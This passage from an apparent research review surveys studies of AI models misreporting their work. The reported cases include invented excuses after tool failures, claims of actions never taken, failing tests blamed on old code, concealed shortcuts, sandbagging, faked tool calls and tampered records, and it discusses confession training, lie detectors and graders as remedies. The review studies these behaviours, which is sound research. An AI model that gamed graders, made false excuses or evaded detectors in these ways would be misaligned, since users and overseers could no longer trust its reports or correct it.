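Ordinary training made unfaithful explanations clearly more common on BiasQA with the larger reward model and changed their frequency little in the other cases. When the researchers took the majority answer from 16 samples instead, the BiasQA rate with the larger reward model rose from 14.1% to 25.0%, and the Math Book rate rose by about 7 points with either reward model. Across both measures, the added sentence led to fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary training in 14 of 16 comparisons. The reductions were much larger on BiasQA than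 on Math Book, where most were small.

The remedy gives the reward model information about the hint, so an explanation that hides the hint scores no better than one that admits it. Confession training addresses the same problem by rewarding a separate honest report.

Ferreira and colleagues could do this because they knew exactly which hint to remove. A developer rarely knows in advance what a model might hide. For the failing test, though, a developer could do the equivalent simply by appending the test result to every answer that the reward model scores, whether or not the assistant mentions it. The reward model would then score a false excuse alongside the evidence against it, though some AI judges accepted excuses even when shown such evidence.

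In this study, the model conceals its use of the book, much as it would by handing over the broken function without mentioning the test. It never admits to using the book, so it offers no excuse for doing so.

### Justifications without a reward for justifying

The experiment closest to the subject of excuses is in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025). Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B to behave in a certain way, without rewarding excuses, and later instructed it to do the opposite. One of the five versions rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the others rewarded recommending the risky option, the safe option, the immediate payoff or the delayed one.

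In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring response good and the lowest-scoring bad, then trained the model on both. Afterwards they tested it with a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that conflicted with its training. For example, a model trained to favour immediate payoffs was told to put long-term value first.

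As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and justified breaking it more often. One recommended an immediate reward over a larger delayed one, writing, "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.

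These are justifications, since the model defends its choice without blaming anything else. Its remark about not needing the reward resembles denial of injury. In its remark about raising awareness, it claims a good cause, which is somewhat like an appeal to loyalties. Both remarks come before the final answer, and Sykes and Matza argued that such justifications can come before the act they justify.

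Training could not have rewarded these justifications, because the constitution appeared only in the tests. In the four versions about payoffs and risk, the score also depended only on which option the model recommended. Justifications can therefore arise as a by-product when a model is instructed not to do something it was trained to do. Preference-based training could then make them more common if raters like them, but the experiment did not test that.

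The test prompt probably encouraged some of the justifying. In the payoff and risk versions, the model had to state what it thought was the right answer before working through the principles, which can lead it to defend its first choice. When Howe and Carroll told the model simply to follow the constitution rigorously, it did so more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased during training, but less smoothly.

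An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used a five-point scale to rate how motivated the reasoning was. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the responses, matching the judge's score exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46, so the trend is unlikely to come from the judge alone. Motivated reasoning sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers that it had correctly flagged when it did not see the reasoning.

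Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model, and every training example conflicted with the later instructions. Real training data would contain far fewer conflicts. Howe and Carroll raise but do not answer the question of whether problematic examples making up 5% of a dataset would produce the same behaviour 5% of the time or have no effect on the model.

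## Excuses observed in models and agents

Few studies of models performing tasks count excuses separately from silence and false claims of success. In the two that come closest, agents invented an excuse in at most about 4% of replies when their tools failed. They were much more likely to present a result they did not have.

### When a tool returns nothing useful

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what agents tell the user when a tool fails without reporting an error. They wrote 1,024 requests, each for a specific value, such as the balance of a fictional account, that the agent could get only by calling a tool. The tool always returned something unusable. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger Gemini model labelled the replies.

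A dishonest reply could take two forms. The agent could state a value, either by making one up or by repeating the unusable text as if it were the answer. Or it could give no value and invent a reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", even though the tool existed for that purpose. In Scott and Lyman's terms, this false excuse is an appeal to defeasibility, since the agent claims that it was not free or able to do what the user asked.

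Between 10 and 25% of replies were dishonest, depending on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and nearly all of the dishonest replies asserted a value. The table covers three prompts written by the researchers and three that come with popular software for building agents. The rates for invented reasons come from subtracting one published rate from another.

| System prompt | Asserted a value | Invented a reason | Total |
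|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tool results | 8.43% | 1.74% | 10.17% |
| Base the answer on the tool's value | 13.95% | 0.15% | 14.10% |
| The same, worded more firmly | 12.06% | 0% | 12.06% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 0% | 12.06% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.02% | 0.39% | 13.41% |
| CrewAI | 24.63% | 0.04% | 24.67% |

The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a slightly different procedure, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest. In the first row, 12 of 688 replies invented a reason, while in the second only one did, but more replies asserted a value. Telling an agent to rely on its tool may therefore lead it to give false answers in place of some excuses, though the counts are small.

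Invented reasons are also easy to overcount. In 336 of the requests, the user wanted something the tool was not designed to supply, so a refusal that cited the tool's limits gave a true reason. The AI judge sometimes labelled these reasons as invented. A human annotator checked ten such labels and rejected all of them, and Sethi and colleagues left the 336 requests out of their main analysis.

Whether the tool returned an error status had the largest effect on honesty. The agent with the second prompt in the table never replied dishonestly when it did, but 18.8% of replies were dishonest when the tool returned "ok" with an unusable result. The rate was highest, at 45.3%, when the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". That figure may exaggerate the harm, because repeating the placeholder counted as asserting a value, even though a user who reads "The balance is [REDACTED]" can tell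 that something is missing.

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87% (from 97 to 6) with a short addition to the prompt. It required the agent to start its answer by stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text. Instructing the agent to check the tool's result, without giving it a failure label to choose, reduced dishonest replies only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that agents need an approved alternative to answering, though the list of failures may also have helped.

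With the three ready-made prompts, the addition cut dishonest replies by half to four fifths. Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so nobody knows whether the addition also makes agents reject good results. Some replies correctly began with "FAILED" but then gave a false reason for the failure. A developer can tell from the label that a tool failed, but a user who reads on may still get an excuse.

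### Borrowing the language of privacy

A developer can also make excuses more common by accident. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models from OpenAI and Meta 30 routine business requests and tools that failed without an error message. With a neutral prompt, the models invented a restriction in one of 396 usable replies. When Singh added two sentences telling them to prioritise privacy and not to share confidential information, they invented one in 15 of 380 replies (3.95%). One of these replies read, "The user's contact details are not available due to privacy and security concerns."

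Nine of the 15 excuses were about medical records, although only two of the 30 requests were. At most 32 conversations were about medical records, so more than a quarter of them ended in this kind of excuse. The average rate over all tasks can be low even when the rate is high on the few tasks where a particular excuse is plausible.

Singh classes these refusals as false because no rule in the prompt covered the particular record. That is debatable, since an instruction not to share confidential information could reasonably cover a patient's allergies. Singh tested only failed tools, and a run with working tools would help settle the question. If the model shared the allergies when it had them, privacy was not the reason for withholding them. If it still refused, the stated reason may have been the real one.

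This study's fabrication rate, 56.6% with the neutral prompt, is also hard to interpret because it includes replies that many people would call fair reports. For example, when the tool returned nothing, a reply saying that no profile data was available counted as fabrication.

### Actions that never happened

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce described a more elaborate kind of excuse in a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model claimed to have taken actions it could not take, such as running code on a laptop. When users pointed out that a result was wrong, it sometimes blamed a slip in copying the result. This is a false excuse by appeal to accident, in which the model admits that the number it gave is wrong but maintains that it computed the right one.

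Transluce suggested several contributing causes. A model that earns reward only for correct final answers has little reason to admit that it cannot do something. o3 also could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to reconstruct the process. Transluce could not test these hypotheses because it had no access to the training.

Newer models still sometimes claim to have taken actions they cannot take. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test of 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, read a file or do something similar without giving it the tools. Mythos 5 misled the user in 13% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5%. Anthropic built the set from prompts that an earlier model got wrong, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The test did not include follow-up questions about the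 invented output, and o3 made its excuses in response to such questions.

### Failures blamed on existing code

A coding agent can blame a failure on the earlier state of the project, which the user often cannot easily check. Transluce found examples of this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. When agents skipped tests, they frequently claimed that the failures already existed or that the tests concerned unrelated files. The first claim is an excuse by scapegoating, because it blames earlier work, and the second is a justification by denial of injury, because it treats skipping the tests as harmless. Agents seldom checked whether the failures were old, so most cases remained ambiguous, and Transluce gives no rate for them.

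It reports that an AI judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, after a second model had challenged each severe verdict. In severe overselling, an agent makes its work look much more complete or better tested than it is. Most overselling involves no excuse, because the agent does not admit to a fault.

One of these sessions closely resembles the experiments with failed tools. An agent had to interview a user and record the user's decisions, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. The agent recorded a dozen specific decisions anyway. When the confused user asked where they had come from, the agent conceded, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself". It did not blame the broken tool, although that would have been partly true.

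Anthropic's system card includes a test of how models report failed coding work. The researchers gave a model the record of a session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked it to summarise what it had done. They chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. A summary counted as dishonest if it did not tell the user about the failures. The test therefore measures omission, so a summary that mentioned a failing test but wrongly called it unreliable might have passed.

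In a related test, a script calculated average ages but counted people with no recorded age as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and explained how to undo the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention" of the existing code, but it also told the user that they made the results too low and offered a fix. Calling a bug a convention is a mild justification, but the disclosure and the offered fix still make the note close to an honest error report. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to present such defects as deliberate design choices.

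Complaints from users cover a wider range of work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. In 10.3% of them the agent misreported what it had done, and in 3.1% it misstated its tools or abilities. One agent gave the same false excuse as in the tool experiments, saying it could not send email although the user had connected it to Gmail. The percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how often agents make such false statements. The complaints probably also miss the most successful excuses, since a user who believes one has no reason to complain.

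None of these studies reports how often agents blame existing bugs, unreliable tests or the user.

### Do agents clear themselves?

The agents in *Audit Without Verification* at first seemed to shift blame to protect themselves, as people often do, when they tried to trace a defect through a supply chain. With six companies in the chain, GPT-4.1 Mini named the right step 37.2% of the time when the defect came from another company, but 6.1% when it came from the agent's own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

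The difference came from the agents' positions in the chain. An agent at the step where a defect enters finds it in the incoming material and assumes it came from further up. An agent further down does not have this problem. Shifting blame to another firm could not explain the difference, because it also appeared in a chain run by a single company. Accuracy one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% there, depending only on where the defect had entered, and accuracy at matching positions was similar when three companies shared the chain.

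This result doesn't rule out that agents make excuses for their own mistakes, because the researchers had planted the defects and the agents had done nothing wrong. At most, the agents were protecting a company's reputation.

Mistaken blame also misled an AI auditor, even with no motive behind it. The auditor read the agents' reports to find the origin of the defect. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had named the true origin, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of cases. After the researchers deleted the clause naming a suspected step, the rate rose to 45.2%. An explanation that blames an earlier step could mislead an AI judge in the same way.

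### Four possible causes

*Imitation of human text.* Models learn from writing in which people explain their mistakes, and many false excuses would be true if a person gave them. A person who ran a calculation on a laptop might copy the number wrongly. Imitation also explains false claims that bring no obvious benefit. For example, o3 told one user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds and the user would have preferred the faster time. This example is not conclusive, because an AI grader that rewards signs of thorough work might have given credit for the weekend.

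Imitation alone does not explain why related models differ so much. Claude models released within months of one another range from about 4% to 65% on the same test of coding summaries. Differences in later training or general ability must account for much of that gap, at least for silence about failures.

The tool experiments are the best evidence that missing information about the failure can explain dishonesty, since dishonesty almost disappeared when the tool reported an error. An agent that sees "ok" and an empty result may not notice that anything went wrong. The explanation also fits o3, which could not consult its earlier reasoning. But it does not fit the coding summaries, where older models left out failing tests that the record showed. Missing information also explains false answers better than excuses, because an agent must usually have noticed that it has no proper answer before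 it can make an excuse.

Training may reward work that looks complete, and excuses may be a by-product, like the justifications in Howe and Carroll's experiment. In another of Anthropic's tests, models could see leaked answers to the problems they were solving. When the prompt described using leaks as "cheating", every Claude model tested became less likely to mention them in its final explanation, though most admitted it when asked directly. Rewarding models for looking good would produce this pattern, but so would imitation, since people also hide what others call cheating.

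An excuse can itself raise the score while the work stays the same. Halstead and Westover argue this for false accounts of how a model reached its answer. A reward model that cannot see the reasoning has to judge from the output, so other things being equal it will score an answer higher if it claims to have followed the user's method. They make an exception for answers that may turn out wrong, where admitting that the model did not do the full calculation can reduce the penalty. In their example, o3-mini lied about its method more often when a comment in the prompt gave away the result. By the same logic, training should favour false excuses mainly where checking the work will not expose them.

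The best evidence that a current model earns reward for remarks about its work comes from Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being graded while it worked on coding tasks from its training. The model then wrote fewer remarks that flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, while its solutions stayed largely the same. These remarks are not excuses, but they show that a model can learn to write commentary for a grader, and excuses are similar commentary.

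### A comparison that would separate them

These causes can act together, and a developer cannot separate them by counting excuses in a finished model. The developer could instead compare three saved versions of the model on the same failed tasks, including failures that the tools report and failures that they do not. The first version would follow instructions but have had no preference training. The other two would start from the first and go through preference training on identical work, but for one of them the developer would remove all remarks about failures before the grader scored each answer.

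| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Imitation | False excuses are already present before preference training, and neither kind of training adds many |
| Missing information | Every version makes far fewer false excuses when the tool reports the failure |
| Reward for apparent success | Both trained versions make more false excuses, including the one whose grader never saw them |
| Reward for the excuse itself | False excuses increase mainly in the version whose grader read them |

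The version without preference training needs to be chosen carefully, because developers often teach a model to follow instructions with examples written by other models, and those examples may already contain excuses that an earlier round of training rewarded. Counting honest error reports as well as excuses would also matter, because a model that had only learned to write more about its failures would produce more of both.

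A developer running this experiment would need about 1,300 failed tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of false excuses. This assumes a starting rate of 1.74%, as with the neutral prompt in Sethi and colleagues' study.

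## Ways to stop training from rewarding excuses

If a grader cannot tell a false excuse from a true account, lowering the score of every answer that explains away a failure would also penalise true accounts and honest error reports. In the failing-test example, suppose the code is equally broken in all four replies, the test is sound, and the failing case matters to the user. The table gives the points each reply would earn for its note, on top of the same score for the code.

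| Reply | Penalise any explanation | Reward any explanation | Reward only checked truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False excuse | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Justification | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Honest error report | −1 | +1 | +1 |

An honest report of a failure scores higher than both silence and a false excuse only if the grader checks claims and rewards true ones. Deducting a point for every explanation makes silence score best, so training will favour handing over a broken function without comment. Giving a point for every explanation rewards the false excuse as much as the honest report, and a rater who believes the excuse will probably score the code higher too. Rewarding true claims doesn't encourage deliberate failure, as long as a true statement that everything works earns the same point.

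However, if a checker mistakenly accepts the false excuse 30% of the time, the excuse earns 0.3 points on average. A model that doesn't know what went wrong, and so has no honest report to give, would then score higher by inventing an excuse than by staying silent. Deducting a point for every refuted claim removes this incentive, because the excuse then earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. With the deduction, a false excuse beats silence only if the checker accepts it more than half the time.

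A penalty also has to fall on the answers that deserve it. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two penalties for cheating on coding tasks, one based on a detector trained on what the code did and the other on a score derived from the model's self-report. Honest, working solutions averaged a suspicion score of 0.007 with the behaviour-based detector but 0.30 with the self-report method, later rising to 0.37. Honest solutions were also rarer under the self-report penalty (16.8% against 21.5%), though with only seven pairs of training runs, that gap could be due to chance.

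Automatic lie detectors could do some of the checking. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, found that these detectors reduce deception in preference training if they catch a large share of lies, the training uses answers that the current model did not generate, and a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Otherwise, the model may learn to evade the detector. Anthropic reports that specially trained detectors sometimes barely beat models simply prompted to look for lies. It also points out that a detector scores only assertions, so a model can conceal much without asserting anything false. A detector would find nothing wrong with the silent reply, or with an excuse that blames a real timeout and leaves out the copy of the documentation in the project folder.

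### Confession training

OpenAI has tried leaving the score of the main answer alone and rewarding honesty somewhere else. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers a request, and the developer scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession, which is a report on the answer it has just given.
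3. The model lists the instructions and objectives that the answer should have satisfied, stated or implied. It says whether the answer satisfied each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never changes the score of the main answer.

An assistant that blamed a valid test would keep any reward the excuse had earned, and could earn more by admitting in the confession that it had no grounds for blaming the test.

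OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests.

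The summary also breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, meaning invented facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to 95.3%, so a few cases are missing. Among the rest, the model failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of 42.1) and confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the cases without one (11.0 out of 53.2). A developer who relied on the confessions would miss few hallucinations but spend a good deal of time on false alarms.

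### Why honesty might be the easier choice

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that can fool the grader of its main answer usually has no reason to fool the grader of its confession, even if it could. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also work 50% of the time. But the model can point to the trick, and a grader can confirm one specific admission much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. An honest confession earns more reward on average than a denial if the grader confirms honest confessions more than 50% of the time.

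An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. When asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words, the model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its true length. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

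The argument applies to some excuses better than others. When the assistant admits that it blamed a test without ever examining it, the grader can confirm this from the log. But if the assistant blamed a slow website that left no trace in the log, the grader may find "I made that up" as hard to confirm as the original excuse is to refute, in which case honesty would have no clear advantage.

### What confessions leave out

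Training improved confessions only modestly. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions even before the training. The training may therefore have made confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. Barak and colleagues found that the training had little effect when the model had behaved well. When the model had behaved badly, it became more likely to confess the behaviour as a failure, whereas before training it had often only expressed doubt about whether the behaviour had occurred.

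Results seemed to get worse on one test, which involved sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The model had read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. It was honest about the fault but left out the cause, which is the part that matters most for excuses.

A confession can admit a failure and still contain an excuse. In OpenAI's paraphrase of the confession about the chef's letter, the model admitted that the word counts were wrong, but called the word-count requirement "the most stringent constraint" and said it had made an attempt. It had decided to approximate the counts in its reasoning before writing the letter. The remark about difficulty may well be true, but a confession format that focuses on whether the answer met each objective gives the model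 little reason to explain accurately why it did not.

A model's written reasoning can show what caused an answer better than its confession does. Barak and colleagues compared monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that read its confessions, testing whether they could detect that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the confessions were less useful. The researchers suggest using both, since a confession may cover only what developers thought to ask about.

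A model also cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to genuine confusion. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The software returned errors for malformed commands but rarely for bad business decisions. In one task the agent decided, with no evidence, that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge. If asked to confess, it would not have reported this mistake, because it had not noticed it.

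Agents often have some idea of what they have done, though. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents exploited one. In 404 of them (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method in its text, and in 291 it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. In Ozer and Nti's experiments, 34% of cheating agents called their approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Confession training is most likely to work in cases like these.

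A more basic limitation for excuses is that users read the main answer, and confession training doesn't make raters or AI judges less likely to reward excuses there. The model can still blame the test in its main answer while admitting the truth to the developer in its confession. A developer could use confessions to find such answers, or show the confessions to users. But if the developer also used them to lower the main answer's score, admitting a fault would again reduce the model's reward, giving it a reason to stop confessing.

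*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for normal work, which could in theory make that work worse. The paper places its own honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer. This protects the main answer from side effects, but also means training the reporter cannot make the main answer more honest.

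### Which honesty training carries over

A developer cannot train a model on every excuse it might make, so honesty learned in one kind of task has to carry over to others. Early results were promising. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them, but it always told the truth when asked whether its answer was right. They then gave the model much longer tasks, each with goals it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more.

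Before training, the model denied having a secret goal every time. Afterwards, it admitted the goal almost every time, and when it had no secret goal, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. As with confessions, the training changed what the model said under questioning, but the model was just as likely as before to pursue the goal.

One part of the study comes close to testing excuses. The researchers gave some models a decoy, much like a prepared false excuse, in the form of an innocent goal that would explain their suspicious actions if anyone asked. The trained model used the decoy in 10 to 32% of interrogations, depending on the task, and the decoy reduced how much the model revealed about its real goal in only one of the four tasks. But the model got the decoy from the researchers and had not learned from a rater that it would work.

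In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the original method works only if the model also learns to give wrong answers, which it then keeps giving. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, a model trained with their version of the method was wrong 48% of the time. They therefore tried training the model to admit mistakes it had really made. This kept the error rate at 11%, close to the untrained model's 9%, but the honesty it taught generalized much less well.

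The difference was clearest when the model was told to hide its mistakes. The researchers wrote a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, told the model to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked it whether the answer was true. They took how often the model confessed to a mistake when the answer was wrong and subtracted how often it did so when the answer was right.

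| Wrong answers used in training | Difference in confession rates under pressure | Errors on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the researchers | 48 points | 48% |
| The model's own | 5 points | 11% |

The untrained model also scored about 5 points under this pressure. With milder instructions to defend the answer, both kinds of training helped, including training on real mistakes.

Wrong answers that the model gave 13% of the time worked no better in training than those it gave 65% of the time. This counts against the obvious explanation, that a model believes its own mistakes and so learns nothing from them about admitting what it knows to be false. Chaurasia and colleagues regard the cause as unresolved. They used one model and mostly a single training run for each version, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, collecting a model's real failures and teaching it to admit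 them would be a less promising way to stop excuses.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also gives reason for caution. In a customer-service task, a customer was owed a card refund for a charging station that had arrived without its power adapter. A small Llama model invented a store-credit policy to justify refusing the refund. After honesty training, it issued the refund and made no false claim, though this is a single example. For a Qwen model in the same study, honesty training lowered the rate of deception from 21% to 17 or 18%, but the margins of error were so wide that the true effect could have been a substantial rise or fall.

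Honesty training may also work better for some faults than others. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared it with a trained "observer" on five tests. Honesty training was better at revealing sycophancy, worse at revealing reward hacking, and slightly worse on average. The reward hacking result is more relevant here because false excuses are closer to reward hacking than to sycophancy.

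Some gains in honesty scores may have little to do with honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) further trained Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive facts, and found that training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also raised honesty scores considerably. Most of the gain disappeared when DeepSeek rewrote the Alpaca answers, perhaps because the original answers had taught the models different political views. An experiment on excuses would need a similar control, since any further training might change how a model talks about its failures.

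In the forum post *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models on plausible but false reasoning and found little spread to unrelated kinds of dishonesty. This is reassuring, because a model that learns to blame tests for its failures may not become dishonest in general. But it also suggests that models have no single disposition to lie that a developer could train away.

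### Changing what the grader sees

Confession training and honesty training keep the original scoring. A developer could instead address the preferences of raters and AI judges directly by changing the scoring so that excuses receive lower scores.

One simple change is to have raters score the work before they see the notes. A rater would first see only the two versions of the repaired function and score each, then read the notes and score them separately for accuracy and usefulness. The first scores have to be final because, once they have seen an explanation, AI judges often accept an answer they had rejected. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a similar order for a different purpose. When a model proposes a change to the grading criteria, reference judges assess a sample answer before they see the proposal, so that it cannot influence them.

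Nobody seems to have measured how scoring the work before the note about it affects excuses. This would roughly double the number of judgements, and raters must be able to separate the work from the note. That is easy for a program but hard for an essay, where a caveat may be part of the argument. A rater who scores the work alone can also miss a fault that the note would have revealed, so the second round must reward honest reports enough to offset what a model gains in the first by not disclosing the fault.

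Showing graders what happened makes false excuses easier to catch. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an evaluator who credits a claimed success without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work. The same is true of an evaluator who accepts a claimed obstacle without examining them. Adding facts about a hint to a reward model's input has made some explanations more faithful.

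*Truthgate* (2026) shows how a record of an agent's work can help a judge check the agent's report. A small Qwen model acted as a coding agent on programs with one faulty function, and some tasks were impossible because two tests contradicted each other. The computer running the agent logged every file change and reran the original tests on the final code. An AI judge then compared the agent's report with this record. The agent never hid a failure in 36 impossible tasks, which suggests that the true rate of hidden failures on such tasks is below about 8%.

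The wording of the task also affected how the agent reported failure. When the prompt contained the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the agent reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, although it still mentioned the problem. The sentence gives the model an approved way to report failure, as does the requirement to begin with "OK" or "FAILED" in the tool experiments.

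*Truthgate* checked for hidden failures but not for excuses. An agent that reported a failing test but falsely called the test unreliable would have passed. Catching that excuse requires checking the test itself, because a log shows only that the test failed.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record, because it could otherwise fake a timeout to excuse its failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that expected the scorer to read their records experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls.

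Good records still take time to read, and human raters may ignore them, as most participants in the Theta experiment ignored the source links. A developer could have a program extract the relevant line, such as "1 of 12 tests failed", and put it next to the answer. AI judges would read the record more reliably, but some have accepted excuses even when shown contrary evidence, and warnings about persuasion have only partly helped.

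*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* adds that the difficulty of the training tasks matters. If the tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them, rewarding it for finishing is no different from rewarding it for saying it finished. The difference appears only later, on harder work. Any remedy that rewards honest error reports therefore needs training tasks that the model sometimes fails.

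### Rating after the consequences

A rater who is unaffected by the result may like an excuse that a user would soon regret believing. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by delaying the rating. They used restaurant recommendations, course advice, and the simulated shop in which ordinary training had taught models to claim that products had features they lacked.

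In ordinary training, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and rates the conversation. In the new method, the customer first decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacks 8K resolution. The rating comes only after that. The assistant's claims can influence the decision to buy, but the simulation of the outcome leaves them out, so the assistant cannot improve the outcome by describing it well. Liang and colleagues argue that this protects the rating even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

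Researchers trained one Llama model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given with hindsight, then had 200 people use one or the other. Each person gave a rating before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
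| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The value is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. People were about equally satisfied with both models at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference. Hindsight training on the shopping task also improved results on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy.

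The method should work on some excuses, though Liang and colleagues did not test any. If the assistant falsely calls the failing test unreliable, the user may release the program and see it crash, whereas a user told that the repair is incomplete will probably delay the release. On the scale used for the shop, the excuse would score −1 and the honest report 0, and no one would need to judge the wording of the notes.

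Hindsight helps less when the excuse does not affect what the user does next. A user who reads "The package server was down, so I could not run the tests" has the same reason to run them as one who reads "I did not run the tests." The outcome is the same even if the server was working, so the false excuse would not lower the rating. The method also needs a simulated decision and outcome for every rated conversation, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may be too complex for a simple simulation. For example, a flaw in a program might take months to cause trouble.

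### A rule against self-justification

Developers can also write criteria that forbid certain remarks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives an unusually specific example. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model used several lists of criteria to compare pairs of its own answers. One list, meant to prevent reward hacking, ruled out opening compliments to the user and "explicit justification", which is any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. Sentences that only describe the content are allowed.

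This acts on the AI judge's preferences, and it costs almost nothing to add. It should work well against empty self-praise such as "This solution fully addresses your requirements". Its effect on the failing-test replies is less certain:

- Silence contains nothing to penalise.
- "The failing case does not matter" probably breaks the rule, because it argues that the repair is good enough.
- "The test is unreliable" could go either way. It defends the repair, but on its face it is a statement about the test.
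- "The repair is incomplete and does not yet cover that case" does not break the rule, since it explains what is wrong with the answer.

So far the rule looks better than a penalty on every explanation. But Moonshot also concedes in the report that its criteria prohibit self-assessments, disclaimers and hedges such as "this may not be accurate", and that the model may therefore sound more certain than it should. An honest error report is a self-assessment, so a judge who applied these criteria strictly would penalise it but not silence about the error, as in the first column of the payoff table. Moonshot did not measure the rule's separate effect on excuses or anything else.

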